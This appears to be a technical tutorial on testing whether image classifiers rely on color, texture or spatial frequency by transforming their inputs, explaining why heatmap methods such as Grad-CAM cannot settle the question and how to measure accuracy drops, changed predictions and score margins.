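# Testing whether a vision model relies on texture, color or spatial frequency by transforming its input

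## What an input-transformation test is and what it can show

An input-transformation test is a way to find out what kind of visual evidence an image classifier uses. The tester alters one property of a trained model's input images, such as color or fine detail, while keeping the rest of each image as intact as possible, and measures how the model's predictions change. Vision scientists use these tests to compare neural networks with human observers, and auditors of medical classifiers use them to catch models that get the right answers for reasons a doctor would reject.

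Suppose a classifier has to tell psoriasis from eczema in photographs. Nearly all the psoriasis pictures come from a clinic whose camera adds a yellowish cast, and nearly all the eczema pictures come from a clinic whose camera adds a bluish one. A network trained on these pictures can do very well by learning the cast and little else. It also does well on held-out pictures, perhaps 95% correct, because those come from the same two cameras. When the held-out pictures are converted to grayscale, the same network's accuracy drops to about 50%, which is what guessing would give with two equally common conditions. The rash's borders, scaling and layout survive the conversion, so the drop shows that the network depended on something in the color.

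Each part of this invented example has a counterpart in practice. *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection* reports color errors that vary between skin-imaging devices, largest in smartphones and still noticeable in a professional camera. Image source can also be correlated with class. In *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning for Differentiating Vitiligo and Postinflammatory Hypopigmentation*, all 176 vitiligo images came from one hospital in Jordan, while the 156 images of the other condition came partly from that hospital and partly from public websites. A classifier trained on these images could use differences between the sources to help distinguish the two conditions, though it may not.

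Some deployed classifiers respond to color casts. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-cancer classifiers, two of them smartphone apps. They digitally shifted the color of 20,260 skin images and compared each classifier's predictions before and after. A pinker tint moved the predictions of DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model, toward "benign" and those of the app Scanoma toward "malignant". The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

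### The test in symbols

Write f for the trained model, x for an image and T for the transformation. The test compares f(x) with f(T(x)) over many images, and the weights of f stay fixed throughout. If the tester knows the correct labels, the simplest comparison is between two accuracies:

A = share of images for which f(x) is the correct label

A_T = share of images for which f(T(x)) is the correct label

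The drop is A − A_T, the accuracy on the original images minus the accuracy on the transformed ones. *HIDANet*, a paper on sorting shrimp post-larvae by growth stage, measures color dependence this way, as accuracy in color minus accuracy in gray. Its grayscale test converts each pixel's red, green and blue values to one gray value, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and copies that value into all three color channels so that the network still accepts the image.

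Accuracy can stay the same even when predictions change. For example, if T turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, twenty predictions have changed but the drop in accuracy is zero. The tester can also count how often f(T(x)) differs from f(x), or average the change in the model's score for a class. Neither measure needs labels.

The comparison is informative only if the correct label still applies after T. A gray photograph of psoriasis still shows psoriasis, and a dermatologist could often recognize it. If an image is blurred into a uniform smear, no label is correct anymore, so a model's failure on it is uninformative. T should also leave the other properties unchanged, though no real transformation does so completely. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, built a test suite on suppression, which means weakening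 one property while sparing the others as far as possible. They concede that suppression reduces a property without eliminating it and can add artifacts, such as the block edges that appear when a program cuts an image into squares and shuffles them.

### Color, texture, shape and spatial frequency

Color here means hue and saturation, which grayscale conversion removes. Texture is a repeated small-scale surface pattern, such as fur or weave, that remains recognizable in a small patch. Global shape is an object's outline and the overall arrangement of its parts, and local shape is the form of individual parts and edges. In a photograph of a cat, the arrangement of head, body and tail is global shape, the point of an ear is local shape, and the fur is texture.

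The boundaries between these properties are not sharp. For example, a leopard's spots are texture in an image of the whole animal but local shape in a close-up of its shoulder. Burgert and colleagues include high-frequency variation and fine surface detail in their definition of texture, so it overlaps with spatial frequency, which other researchers test separately.

Spatial frequency is how fast brightness varies across the image. The idea rests on the Fourier transform, which Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe as a decomposition into a weighted sum of sine waves. In an image, each sine wave is a pattern of smooth light and dark stripes with its own spacing, direction, strength and position. Together, these patterns add up exactly to the original image. Widely spaced stripes supply the slow changes, such as a shadow across a cheek, and narrow ones supply fine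 detail, such as hairs.

Spatial frequency is usually measured in cycles per image, the number of complete light-dark cycles that fit across the image's width. Many networks take images 224 pixels wide. At that size, one cycle per image is a single gradual swing from light to dark and back over the full width. At 28 cycles per image each cycle is 8 pixels wide, and at 56 it is 4. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so the highest possible frequency along a row or column is 112 cycles per image, which is called the Nyquist limit. (Diagonal stripes can go somewhat higher.) According to the University of Washington's *Sampling and the Nyquist rate*, when a camera or a resizing program samples too coarsely, detail beyond this limit can produce an "alias", in which fine stripes appear as coarse ones that were never in the scene.

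Researchers usually divide the range of spatial frequencies into octaves, each spanning a doubling of frequency. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used seven such bands on 224-pixel images. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, label the top octave, 56 to 112 cycles per image, high spatial frequency. According to them, low frequencies carry coarse, global structure, and high frequencies carry fine detail and local texture.

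Treating high spatial frequencies as texture and low ones as shape is a fair rule of thumb, but it has two limitations. Crisp outlines also need high frequencies, so a filter that removes them softens shape as well as textures such as fur. Frequency measured in cycles per image also depends on framing. Photographing the same rash from half the distance halves the frequency of its pattern, even though the skin is unchanged.

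### Availability, reliance, unfamiliarity and legitimacy

When the skin classifier fails on gray images, several different claims are easy to confuse. One is that color is *available* in the data. A property is available if the images contain enough of it to predict the label, whether or not a given model uses it. Training a new model on images that contain little besides that property tests this directly.

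*Structure over color* (Dalton, Ellis and Rakha, 2026) trained separate networks on full-color, gray-only and color-only versions of stained breast cancer slides, with brightness held constant in the color-only version. It tested each network on 271 cases from other institutions, measuring the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of high-grade above lower-grade tumors. The full-color network reached 0.85, the gray one 0.86 and the color-only one 0.81, so brightness and color each contain enough information to grade most tumors. These results don't show how much the full-color network relies on either. It was always trained with color available, so it might do far worse on gray slides than the network trained on them.

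The same caution applies to a result that *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) cites as evidence of shortcut use. Bissoto and colleagues erased the lesion from every skin image and trained a classifier on what remained, and it still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists. This shows that the surroundings predict the diagnosis in those data, but not whether a classifier trained on intact images uses them.

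A particular trained model *relies* on a property of an image if changing only that property changes the model's predictions. Ordinary test accuracy cannot show which properties a model relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with a toy data set of stars and moons, in which the moons are smaller and the two shapes tend to appear in different places. A rule based on shape, the number of white pixels or location solves the test set, as long as the test images come from the same source as the training images. A standard network trained on these data learned the rule based on location.

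A model's reliance on a feature also doesn't depend only on how well that feature predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made images with a circle and a square whose colors both hinted at the class. The square's color was the more dependable hint, but the circle was larger. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too heavily on the circle. (They call dependability "predictivity" and use "availability" for how easily a network can extract a feature, which is a different sense from the one above.) An inventory of what the data offer therefore shows only which features a model might use, and the model itself still has to be tested.

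Accuracy can also drop because the transformed image is unlike the training data as a whole. A network trained only on color photographs may fail on a gray one for this reason. Almost any transformation can trigger this *sensitivity to unfamiliar images*, whatever property the tester meant to remove. Attia and Mukherjee address a related problem when they evaluate a skin classifier on 100 images of darker skin from outside its training data. They score how closely each image's internal features resemble those of the training set, and count errors separately for images that are statistically unlike that set.

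In the two-clinic example, we can separate reliance on the color cast from a reaction to unfamiliar images by giving the psoriasis pictures the cool cast and the eczema pictures the warm one. Both casts appeared in the training images, so if the network's answers swap, reliance on the cast is a better explanation than unfamiliarity. Most properties can't be swapped this easily, and separating the two causes then requires control transformations that disturb the image as much as the test transformation does but leave the property in question intact.

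A test that finds no drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than one that finds a drop. If accuracy holds up in grayscale, the model does not need color for those images. But it may still use color when color is present and rely on shape when it is not, in which case removing either one alone would lower accuracy only slightly.

No transformation can show whether it is wrong for a model to rely on a property. Calling the property a "shortcut" already implies such a judgment, because the word means a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to work. Whether reliance is wrong depends on the task. For example, a melanoma classifier that ignored color would discard evidence that dermatologists use. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification using deep learning* warns that evening out the colors of skin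 images can suppress clinically meaningful pigmentation.

One way to separate legitimate features from bias is to use criteria from clinical practice. Reimers (2021), in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features*, took the legitimate features from the dermatologists' ABCD rule, which covers asymmetry, border, color and dermoscopic structures. The study found that two leading skin classifiers used all of these except color. They also used the patient's age, skin color and the presence of colorful patches, which it classes as bias.

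Other cases are hard to sort. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but DeGrave and colleagues did not find them in any established diagnostic guideline. Clinicians place rulers beside lesions that worry them, as Attia and Mukherjee point out, so a ruler does predict malignancy in a clinic's archive. A classifier that relies on the ruler is using the clinician's suspicion as a signal, and that signal is missing in a phone app, where nobody has placed a ruler.

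### Model types and heatmap methods

Most of the experiments concern three types of model. A *convolutional network* slides small learned filters across the image and combines their outputs layer by layer, so early layers respond to small neighborhoods and later ones to larger regions. ResNet-50 is the usual example. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and converts each into a list of numbers. Its layers then pass information between all the patches, however far apart.

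A *vision-language model* learns from images paired with text. CLIP, the best-known early example, learned to match images with their captions, and it classifies an image by finding the class description that fits best. Later models of this type take an image and a question and answer in words.

The main rival to transformation tests is the heatmap, a picture that gives each location of an input a score for its contribution to the model's output. Four methods recur:

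- The *input gradient* is the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly.
- *Integrated Gradients* starts from a baseline, often a black image, and moves in small steps to the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by each pixel's total change, so that the contributions add up to the difference in score between the two images.
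- *Grad-CAM* works on a late layer of a convolutional network. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, sums them, keeps the positive part and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image.
- *Occlusion* covers one patch of the image at a time, usually with gray, and records how far the class score falls. It is itself an input transformation, applied to a place instead of a property.

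All four score locations in the image, but a camera's color cast is present in every pixel. *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the University of Washington's Allen School, discusses the skin-classifier audit with Su-In Lee, who co-authored it. Lee says such maps are quite effective at finding the regions that matter but unsuited to skin images, where the relevant attributes overlap and differ in texture and tone.

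## Why a heatmap does not say whether a model uses texture or color

A color cast is an extreme case because it covers the whole image, but the same difficulty arises when a property is confined to one object. A heatmap has one number for each location, and several properties usually share that location. A patch on a bird's head has a color, a texture and part of an outline, and any of them could be the reason for a high score.

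*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that correctly labels a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap is hottest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the network used the color of these marks, their shape or both. Comparing it with heatmaps of other birds hardly helps, since nearly all highlight the head or upper body whatever the species.

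Their method splits the heatmap by the network's internal feature detectors and shows sample images for each one. For the flicker, the largest contribution came from dotted texture, which lay mostly on the torso, not the head. A likely explanation is that the dots cover much of the bird, so each pixel receives a small share of a large total. The method reduces guesswork, but a person still has to look at the sample images and decide that a detector stands for "dots" or "red spot".

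### A model that averages green

A toy model shows exactly what goes missing. Suppose a model's score for "leaf" is the average green value of the image:

S = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

Here G₁ is the green value of the first pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and N is the number of pixels. This model cannot use shape or texture, because rearranging the pixels in any order does not change its score.

The model receives an image of 100 × 100 pixels. A leaf fills 2,000 of them, each with a green value of 0.8, and the other 8,000 are dark background with a green value of 0.1. The score is 0.24.

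The input gradient is 1/10,000 at every pixel, so the heatmap is uniform. Many methods then multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which gives 0.00008 on the leaf and 0.00001 on the background. The resulting heatmap is the photograph's green channel divided by N, so it shows a bright leaf with a crisp outline.

Both heatmaps are correct. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *local* methods, which describe the effect of a tiny change, from *global* ones, which describe how much each input contributed relative to a baseline. The leaf contributed 0.16 of the 0.24, but a viewer who sees a crisp leaf may well conclude the model recognizes leaf shapes.

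Switching to another heatmap method doesn't help. Ancona and colleagues proved that for a linear model such as this one, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and single-pixel occlusion all give the same result when the baseline is zero, which here means black. If the tester covers pixels with mid-gray instead, the leaf scores stay positive and the background scores turn negative, so the leaf still stands out.

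A second model detects the leaf's outline and ignores its color. Covering any part of the border lowers this model's score, so an occlusion map marks a ring around the leaf. If the covering patch is large compared with the leaf, the ring fills in and becomes a leaf-sized blob. A viewer would interpret this map much like the averaging model's map, as showing that the model uses the leaf. Changing the leaf's color distinguishes the two models. If the leaf's green value falls to 0.1, the averaging model's score drops from 0.24 to 0.10, while the outline model's score stays the same as long as the border remains visible.

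The crisp detail in a heatmap can also come from the photograph rather than from anything the model learned. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, describes multiplication by the input as a "model-independent filter". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of a trained image network, Inception v3, with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The shape of a bird remained visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input even after they had randomized several blocks of layers. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change with the weights.

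Even the plain gradient can trace outlines for a model that has learned nothing about objects. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single random filter, three pixels wide, that adds up the filter's positive outputs over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby outputs are positive. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the heatmap.

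### Why a texture detector lights up the whole animal

The averaging model is artificially simple, but a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday images in 1,000 classes, can have the same problem. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such networks, called BagNets, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 altered so that each of its final features depends on only one small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. It computes the evidence for every class in each square separately, then averages the evidence over all the squares.

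The network's five best guesses included the correct label for 80.5% of images when it used 17-pixel patches and 87.6% when it used 33-pixel patches. With 17-pixel patches, it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that had started the deep-learning boom in image recognition seven years earlier.

Because the evidence simply averages, a BagNet's heatmap is exact. It is the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. Even so, it doesn't reveal the property. Suppose a photograph of a cat contains 100 patches, 40 of them furry, and a fur detector gives each furry patch 5 points toward "cat" and every other patch none. The image scores 2. The heatmap marks the 40 furry patches, and since fur covers the cat and nothing else, together they form the silhouette of a cat. The detector never compared one patch with another. If the same 40 patches lay scattered across the image,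 the score would still be 2. (Patch shuffling, a transformation test, exploits this.)

Real BagNets produce maps of this kind. Brendel and Bethge report that most of the evidence "lies around the shapes of objects", and that eyes and legs matter for animals. A 33-pixel patch can hold a beak or the tip of an ear, so BagNets may well use local shape. They cannot use the global shape of an object much larger than the patch, although a reader could easily conclude from their heatmaps that they do.

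Brendel and Bethge had to look at the highest-scoring patches to find out what the networks had learned. The networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A network classified one image of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of some sliced cucumber. Even looking at such small patches leaves it uncertain which property the network used, since the cucumber pieces were green and also had apple-like edges.

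Unlike BagNets, most networks can combine evidence from distant parts of an image, which is also hard to show in a heatmap. For example, one model might give a score of 1 if it finds both a head and a tail and 0 otherwise, while another gives half a point for each. Covering either part lowers the first model's score by 1 point and the second's by half a point. Since software usually rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, the head and tail look equally bright in both maps, even though only the first model requires them together. According to Ancona and colleagues, one number per input leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture such interactions.

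The two models can be distinguished by comparing the loss from covering both parts at once with the sum of the separate losses. Both models lose 1 point when both parts are covered, but the separate losses add up to 1 in the half-point model and 2 in the other. Brendel and Bethge made this comparison on ordinary networks by replacing patches with their average color, one at a time and together. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, they found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks had more of these interactions, so they are less well described by BagNet's method of adding up evidence from separate patches.

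### What channel sums and coarse grids remove

The input gradient contains some color information, which most displays discard. A color image has three values per pixel, so the gradient does too. In the averaging model, the gradient is 1/N for green and zero for red and blue, which shows that the model uses only green. But a heatmap has one number per pixel, which software commonly computes by adding the three absolute values or taking the largest.

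Adding the gradients of the three color channels at each pixel can give a blank heatmap for a model that depends entirely on color. Suppose the model's score is red minus green, averaged over N pixels. At every pixel, the gradient is +1/N for red, −1/N for green and 0 for blue, so the sum is zero. Taking the largest of the three values instead gives a flat map, identical to that of a model whose score is the average of green.

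Displaying the channels separately helps, but it doesn't cleanly distinguish color from brightness. If a model uses only brightness, as defined by the usual grayscale formula, its gradient is nonzero in all three channels and largest in green, which a viewer might mistake for a preference for green.

Grad-CAM discards information later, when it merges the feature maps into a single heatmap. If one feature map responds to stripes and another to pointed ears, a value of 3 in a heatmap cell could come from either map or both.

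The cells are also large. In a standard ResNet-50 with 224-pixel images, the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. A fur pattern that repeats every 4 pixels repeats eight times within one cell. A leaf 96 pixels wide might fill a block of three by three cells, with its outline passing through all but the center one. After the software enlarges and smooths the grid, a detector of leaf outlines and a detector of leaf veins can produce nearly the same blob.

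### Can the width of a heatmap indicate shape or texture?

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to infer whether a model relies on texture from the size of the highlighted area. In *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*, Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and on copies filtered to smooth away surface texture but keep strong edges. Its Grad-CAM maps covered a larger area than a standard network's and included the outlines of objects. In one photograph of a bird, for example, the standard network's map covered only the body, while the new network's covered the whole bird. They took the larger maps as a sign that the new network relied more on overall shape, and the narrower maps as a sign that the standard network attended to texture.

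The width of a heatmap does not show whether a model uses texture or shape, even though a small patch is enough to recognize a texture and an outline runs around the whole object. A fur detector responds wherever there is fur, so it can produce a wide map, as the BagNet example shows. A detector of local shape may respond only to a beak and produce a narrow map.

The comparison was also weak. Mishra and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not measure their area. The new network's maps were diffuse even on images it got wrong. On images that both networks classified correctly, the new network was also far more confident, with an average top probability of 0.93 against 0.59 for the standard network. Something other than shape may therefore have changed the maps.

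The accuracy results are better evidence than the heatmaps. On Sketch-ImageNet, a collection of drawings with little or no texture, the new network classified 24.5% of images correctly, compared with 13.0% for the standard one. Sketches also differ from photographs in other ways, including color, but this result does measure how well the network classifies images when texture is scarce.

Heatmap width could become informative if someone calibrated it on networks already known to rely on particular cues. BagNets would be natural candidates, and Brendel and Bethge suggest using them to benchmark heatmap methods. Every heatmap would also have to come from the same method, because a difference in width might otherwise come from the method alone. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published adaptations, found that even methods sharing the Grad-CAM label use different internal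 quantities, such as attention maps in some and token embeddings in others.

### What people learn from heatmaps

If heatmaps are limited because they show only location, they should help people most when the thing to learn is which part of the image a model uses. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. People studied a network's answers on a few training images, some with heatmaps and some without, and then predicted its answers on new images without heatmaps.

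In one task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds of training, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. In another task, the network had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and none of the six heatmap methods helped people predict its answers. Colin and colleagues suggest that the highlighted regions looked too similar in the two species for their location to be useful. Across their experiments, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, but three image sets are weak evidence for a general rule.

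The boundary isn't absolute, since several heatmap methods helped somewhat in a task with leaves from two plant families that people could not separate by leaf shape. The maps presumably drew attention to veins or leaf margins, where people could see for themselves what was distinctive. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of such studies, likewise concludes that heatmaps alone are of little use when knowing where to look doesn't directly tell the viewer what matters there.

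Heatmaps may also make people less likely to consider color. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse, and to name the features it was sensitive to. Among people who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the features named were ones a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. For the horse pictures, the group without heatmaps mentioned color and background more often. Nobody had established which features the network used, so it isn't clear which group named them more accurately. The heatmap group was only slightly better at predicting the network's answers, at 60.7% against 55.1%.

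### Heatmaps with a color axis

One partial remedy is to make a separate heatmap for each of several colors. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) does this with MC-RISE. It extends RISE, which blacks out random parts of an image many times and records how the model's score changes.

MC-RISE lays a coarse grid over the image and covers each cell with a probability of one half. Each covered cell gets one of five colors at random: red, green, blue, white or black. The program enlarges and smooths this pattern, shifts it slightly, blends it with the image and runs the model. After 8,000 such runs on one image, it computes a value for every pixel p and color k:

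S(p, k) = average score when color k covers p − average score when p is uncovered

The result is five heatmaps, and comparing them gives information that a single map lacks:

- If the value is negative for all five colors, any covering hurts. The original pattern at that spot matters, and its overall color probably does not.
- If it is negative for some colors and near zero for another, the model seems to depend on the original color there and to treat the harmless paint as similar to it.
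- If it is positive for one color, adding that color would strengthen the class.

On a stop sign, the maps indicated that the red near the rim was important. In another case, a network had mistaken a "priority road" sign for a "no vehicles" sign. Red paint at the center would have raised the score for the right answer, and Hatakeyama and colleagues suspected that overexposure had washed out the color. The center of a German priority-road sign is yellow, which was not one of the five paints, so red may have been only the closest available substitute.

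They also checked the maps by painting over the most important pixels first, each in its most damaging color, and measuring the area under the model's confidence curve. A smaller area means confidence fell faster, which is better. For a ResNet-50 trained on traffic signs, MC-RISE scored 0.020 and RISE 0.063. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, 0.098 against 0.105. The measure favors a method that can choose the colors, but the larger gap on traffic signs is what one would expect if color matters more for them.

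MC-RISE still doesn't separate texture from shape. A flat patch of paint covers both the surface pattern and any outline beneath it, so a value that is negative for every color could come from losing either one. Hatakeyama and colleagues call the shape of a white arrow on a sign "texture". When most of their ImageNet maps looked alike across the five colors, they inferred that the model depended on detailed texture, but shape would explain this equally well.

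The method also works poorly for a uniform color cast. In the example of the two skin clinics, a red square on one part of a photograph leaves the yellowish or bluish cast everywhere else, where the classifier can still use it. Hatakeyama and colleagues propose adding masks that blur the image instead of painting over it, to measure how much sharpness matters at each spot. Each further property would need its own mask, which amounts to running a small input-transformation test at every location.

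## Setting up a test and measuring its effect

A test on whole images starts with a written prediction. For the classifier trained on pictures from two skin clinics, the prediction might be that the network depends on the color cast, so its accuracy will fall in grayscale but change little under a mild blur. Without a written prediction, a tester who tries dozens of transformations will probably find some that lower the model's accuracy, and can invent a reason for each afterward.

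The order of work is:

1. State the suspected property and the result that would count against it.
2. Choose one transformation that removes the property and another that removes something else.
3. Choose a range of strengths, starting with a barely visible change.
4. Decide where in the preprocessing the change happens.
5. Run the model on the same images with and without the change, and compare its answers image by image.

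An audit in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) shows why step 2 asks for two transformations. The researchers trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They used ten versions of a dataset, and in each successive version the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) predicted effusion more strongly. They then used an image generator to redraw each test X-ray as if the beam had come from the other side. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% for classifiers trained on the least biased version to 47% for those trained on the most biased one.

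As a control, the researchers mirrored the original X-rays, shifted them slightly or varied their tones, none of which changed the beam direction. The share of predictions that changed under these edits stayed about the same, so the biased classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to edits in general. The control edits can't rule out artifacts from the generator, but the same generator redrew the images for all ten versions, so its artifacts alone are a poor explanation for the rise.

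A transformation should not be so strong that people can no longer recognize the object. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels each. *SwordBench* (2026) reuses this scheme but leaves out the highest level because it often obscures the object. The levels of different transformations have no common scale. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that matching the damage done by different transformations can reverse whether shape or texture ranks higher.

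### Where to apply the change

Before an image reaches the network, software usually decodes the file, resizes and crops the picture, and rescales the color values using averages from the training data. Most transformations are best applied after the crop and before the color rescaling.

The transformation is best applied after the image is resized and before its color values are rescaled. If a tester blurs a photograph 1,024 pixels wide with a radius of 2 pixels and the software then shrinks it to 224, the blur radius shrinks to less than half a pixel and the network receives an almost sharp image. A photograph that was already 224 pixels wide would keep the full blur. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) resizes all its images before degrading them because the same reduction in resolution harms large images less than small ones. Rescaling the color values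 first causes a different problem, because formulas such as the one for grayscale assume ordinary pixel values.

Apart from the transformation being tested, the original and transformed images must go through identical software. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that some common resizing functions made hair and glasses in portraits look noisy, and that different functions produced different responses inside the same network. According to *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), changing the image decoder or the resizing tool can alter a trained network's accuracy.

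Saving the images can also affect the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored their damaged images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noise test also measures the effect of mild compression. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore reports results for images damaged in memory separately from results for damaged images saved to disk. A simple check is to run the whole procedure with the strength set to zero, which should reproduce the original predictions.

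### The main transformations and their side effects

Every transformation adds some damage of its own. The table lists the usual choices, grouped roughly by the property they target.

| Transformation | What it removes or disrupts | What it mostly spares | Damage it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Hue and saturation | Shape and texture | Areas of equal brightness merge; average color shifts to neutral |
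| Channel shuffle (swaps red, green and blue) | True colors | Edges and texture | False colors; shifted channel averages |
| Patch shuffle | Arrangement of parts; with small patches, also the parts themselves | Color and texture within each patch | Block edges; mixing of object and background |
| Patch rotation (turns each patch in place) | Continuity of outlines | Rough layout and color | Block edges; rotated texture |
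| Grid distortion (bends the image smoothly) | Outlines and the form of parts | Color and rough layout | Stretched or squeezed texture |
| Style transfer | Original texture, often color too | Large outlines | Fragments of shapes from the style image |
| Gaussian blur | Fine texture and detail | Color and coarse layout | Softened outlines |
| Bilateral filter (averages nearby pixels of similar color) | Faint surface pattern | Strong edges and color | Flat, paint-like areas |
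| Low-pass filter | Frequencies above a cutoff | Coarse layout and color | Ringing (ripples beside edges) if the cutoff is abrupt |
| High-pass filter | Coarse layout and shading | Edges and fine detail | Ringing; loss of average brightness and color unless the tester restores them |
| Noise in one frequency band | Legibility of that band | Other bands | Added grain; pixel values cut off at black or white |
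| Shrinking and re-enlarging | Fine detail | Coarse layout and color | Blur, jagged steps or aliasing, depending on the method |
| JPEG compression | Fine detail, especially in color | Coarse layout | Block edges 8 pixels apart; ringing |

It helps to test a property with two transformations whose side effects differ. For example, patch shuffle and grid distortion both disrupt shape, but only patch shuffle adds block edges. If a model fails on both, block edges alone can't explain the failures. Burgert and colleagues used two transformations for each property and got similar results on most datasets. One exception was DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, where shuffling the color channels reduced their classifier's accuracy more than removing color did. This may be because shuffling creates false colors, which can point to the wrong diagnosis in a way that missing colors can't.

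### Relative accuracy

Relative accuracy is the accuracy on transformed images divided by the accuracy on the originals, or A_T / A. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70, relative accuracy is 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78, which suggests the model kept most of its ability.

But with two equally common classes, guessing would already give 0.50. The chance-corrected version subtracts the accuracy of guessing, c, from both numbers:

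(A_T − c) / (A − c) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.50

The model has therefore lost half its advantage over guessing. With 1,000 classes, c is 0.001, and both ratios give 0.78. Burgert and colleagues used the plain ratio to compare people and networks on one set of images, and the corrected ratio to compare datasets with different numbers of classes.

They usually set c to 1 divided by the number of classes, which is too low when one class dominates. If 80% of the images show harmless moles, a model that always answers "mole" scores 0.80. The tester can set c to 0.80, or average the accuracies of the separate classes so that each class counts equally. The corrected ratio is also unstable when the original accuracy is close to chance. With A at 0.55 and c at 0.50, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy lowers the ratio by 0.20.

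Relative measures also help separate robustness from general improvement. On damaged images, ResNet-50's average error was about three-quarters that of the older AlexNet. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much each network's error rose above its error on clean images, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

The measured effect also depends on the rule for counting an answer as correct. Burgert and colleagues required the right category to have a probability above 0.5. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.28 under this rule on images cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled, but 0.36 when they accepted whichever category had the highest probability. Transformations tend to lower a model's confidence, so a threshold counts some correct but low-confidence answers as failures.

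### Changed predictions and score margins

A few predictions may change for reasons unrelated to the transformation, such as small rounding differences when the computer processes images in different batches. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, measures this noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and input orders. The same check works for image classifiers.

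A model can also come close to changing its answer without doing so, and the score margin captures this. Let k be the class that the model prefers for the original image, and let s_j be its raw score for class j. The margin is:

M(x) = s_k(x) − the highest score among the other classes

The tester keeps k fixed and computes the change in margin, M(T(x)) − M(x). Suppose the skin classifier scores a photograph 5.0 for psoriasis and 1.0 for eczema, a margin of 4.0. In grayscale the scores are 3.2 and 2.9, a margin of 0.3. The answer is still psoriasis, but the margin has fallen by 3.7. A negative margin after the transformation would mean that the answer had changed.

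Margins are most useful for comparing transformations on one model. Different models can have very different score scales, so a margin drop of 3.7 may be large for one and small for another. One remedy is to divide each change by the model's typical margin on the original images.

### A paired comparison of 1,000 images

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right. After a transformation, 120 of those become wrong, while 40 of the 100 it originally got wrong become right:

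| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 780 | 120 |
| **Wrong before** | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, a net drop of 8 points, but the predictions for 160 images, or 16%, change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The total share of changed predictions may be higher, because with more than two classes the model can switch from one wrong answer to another.

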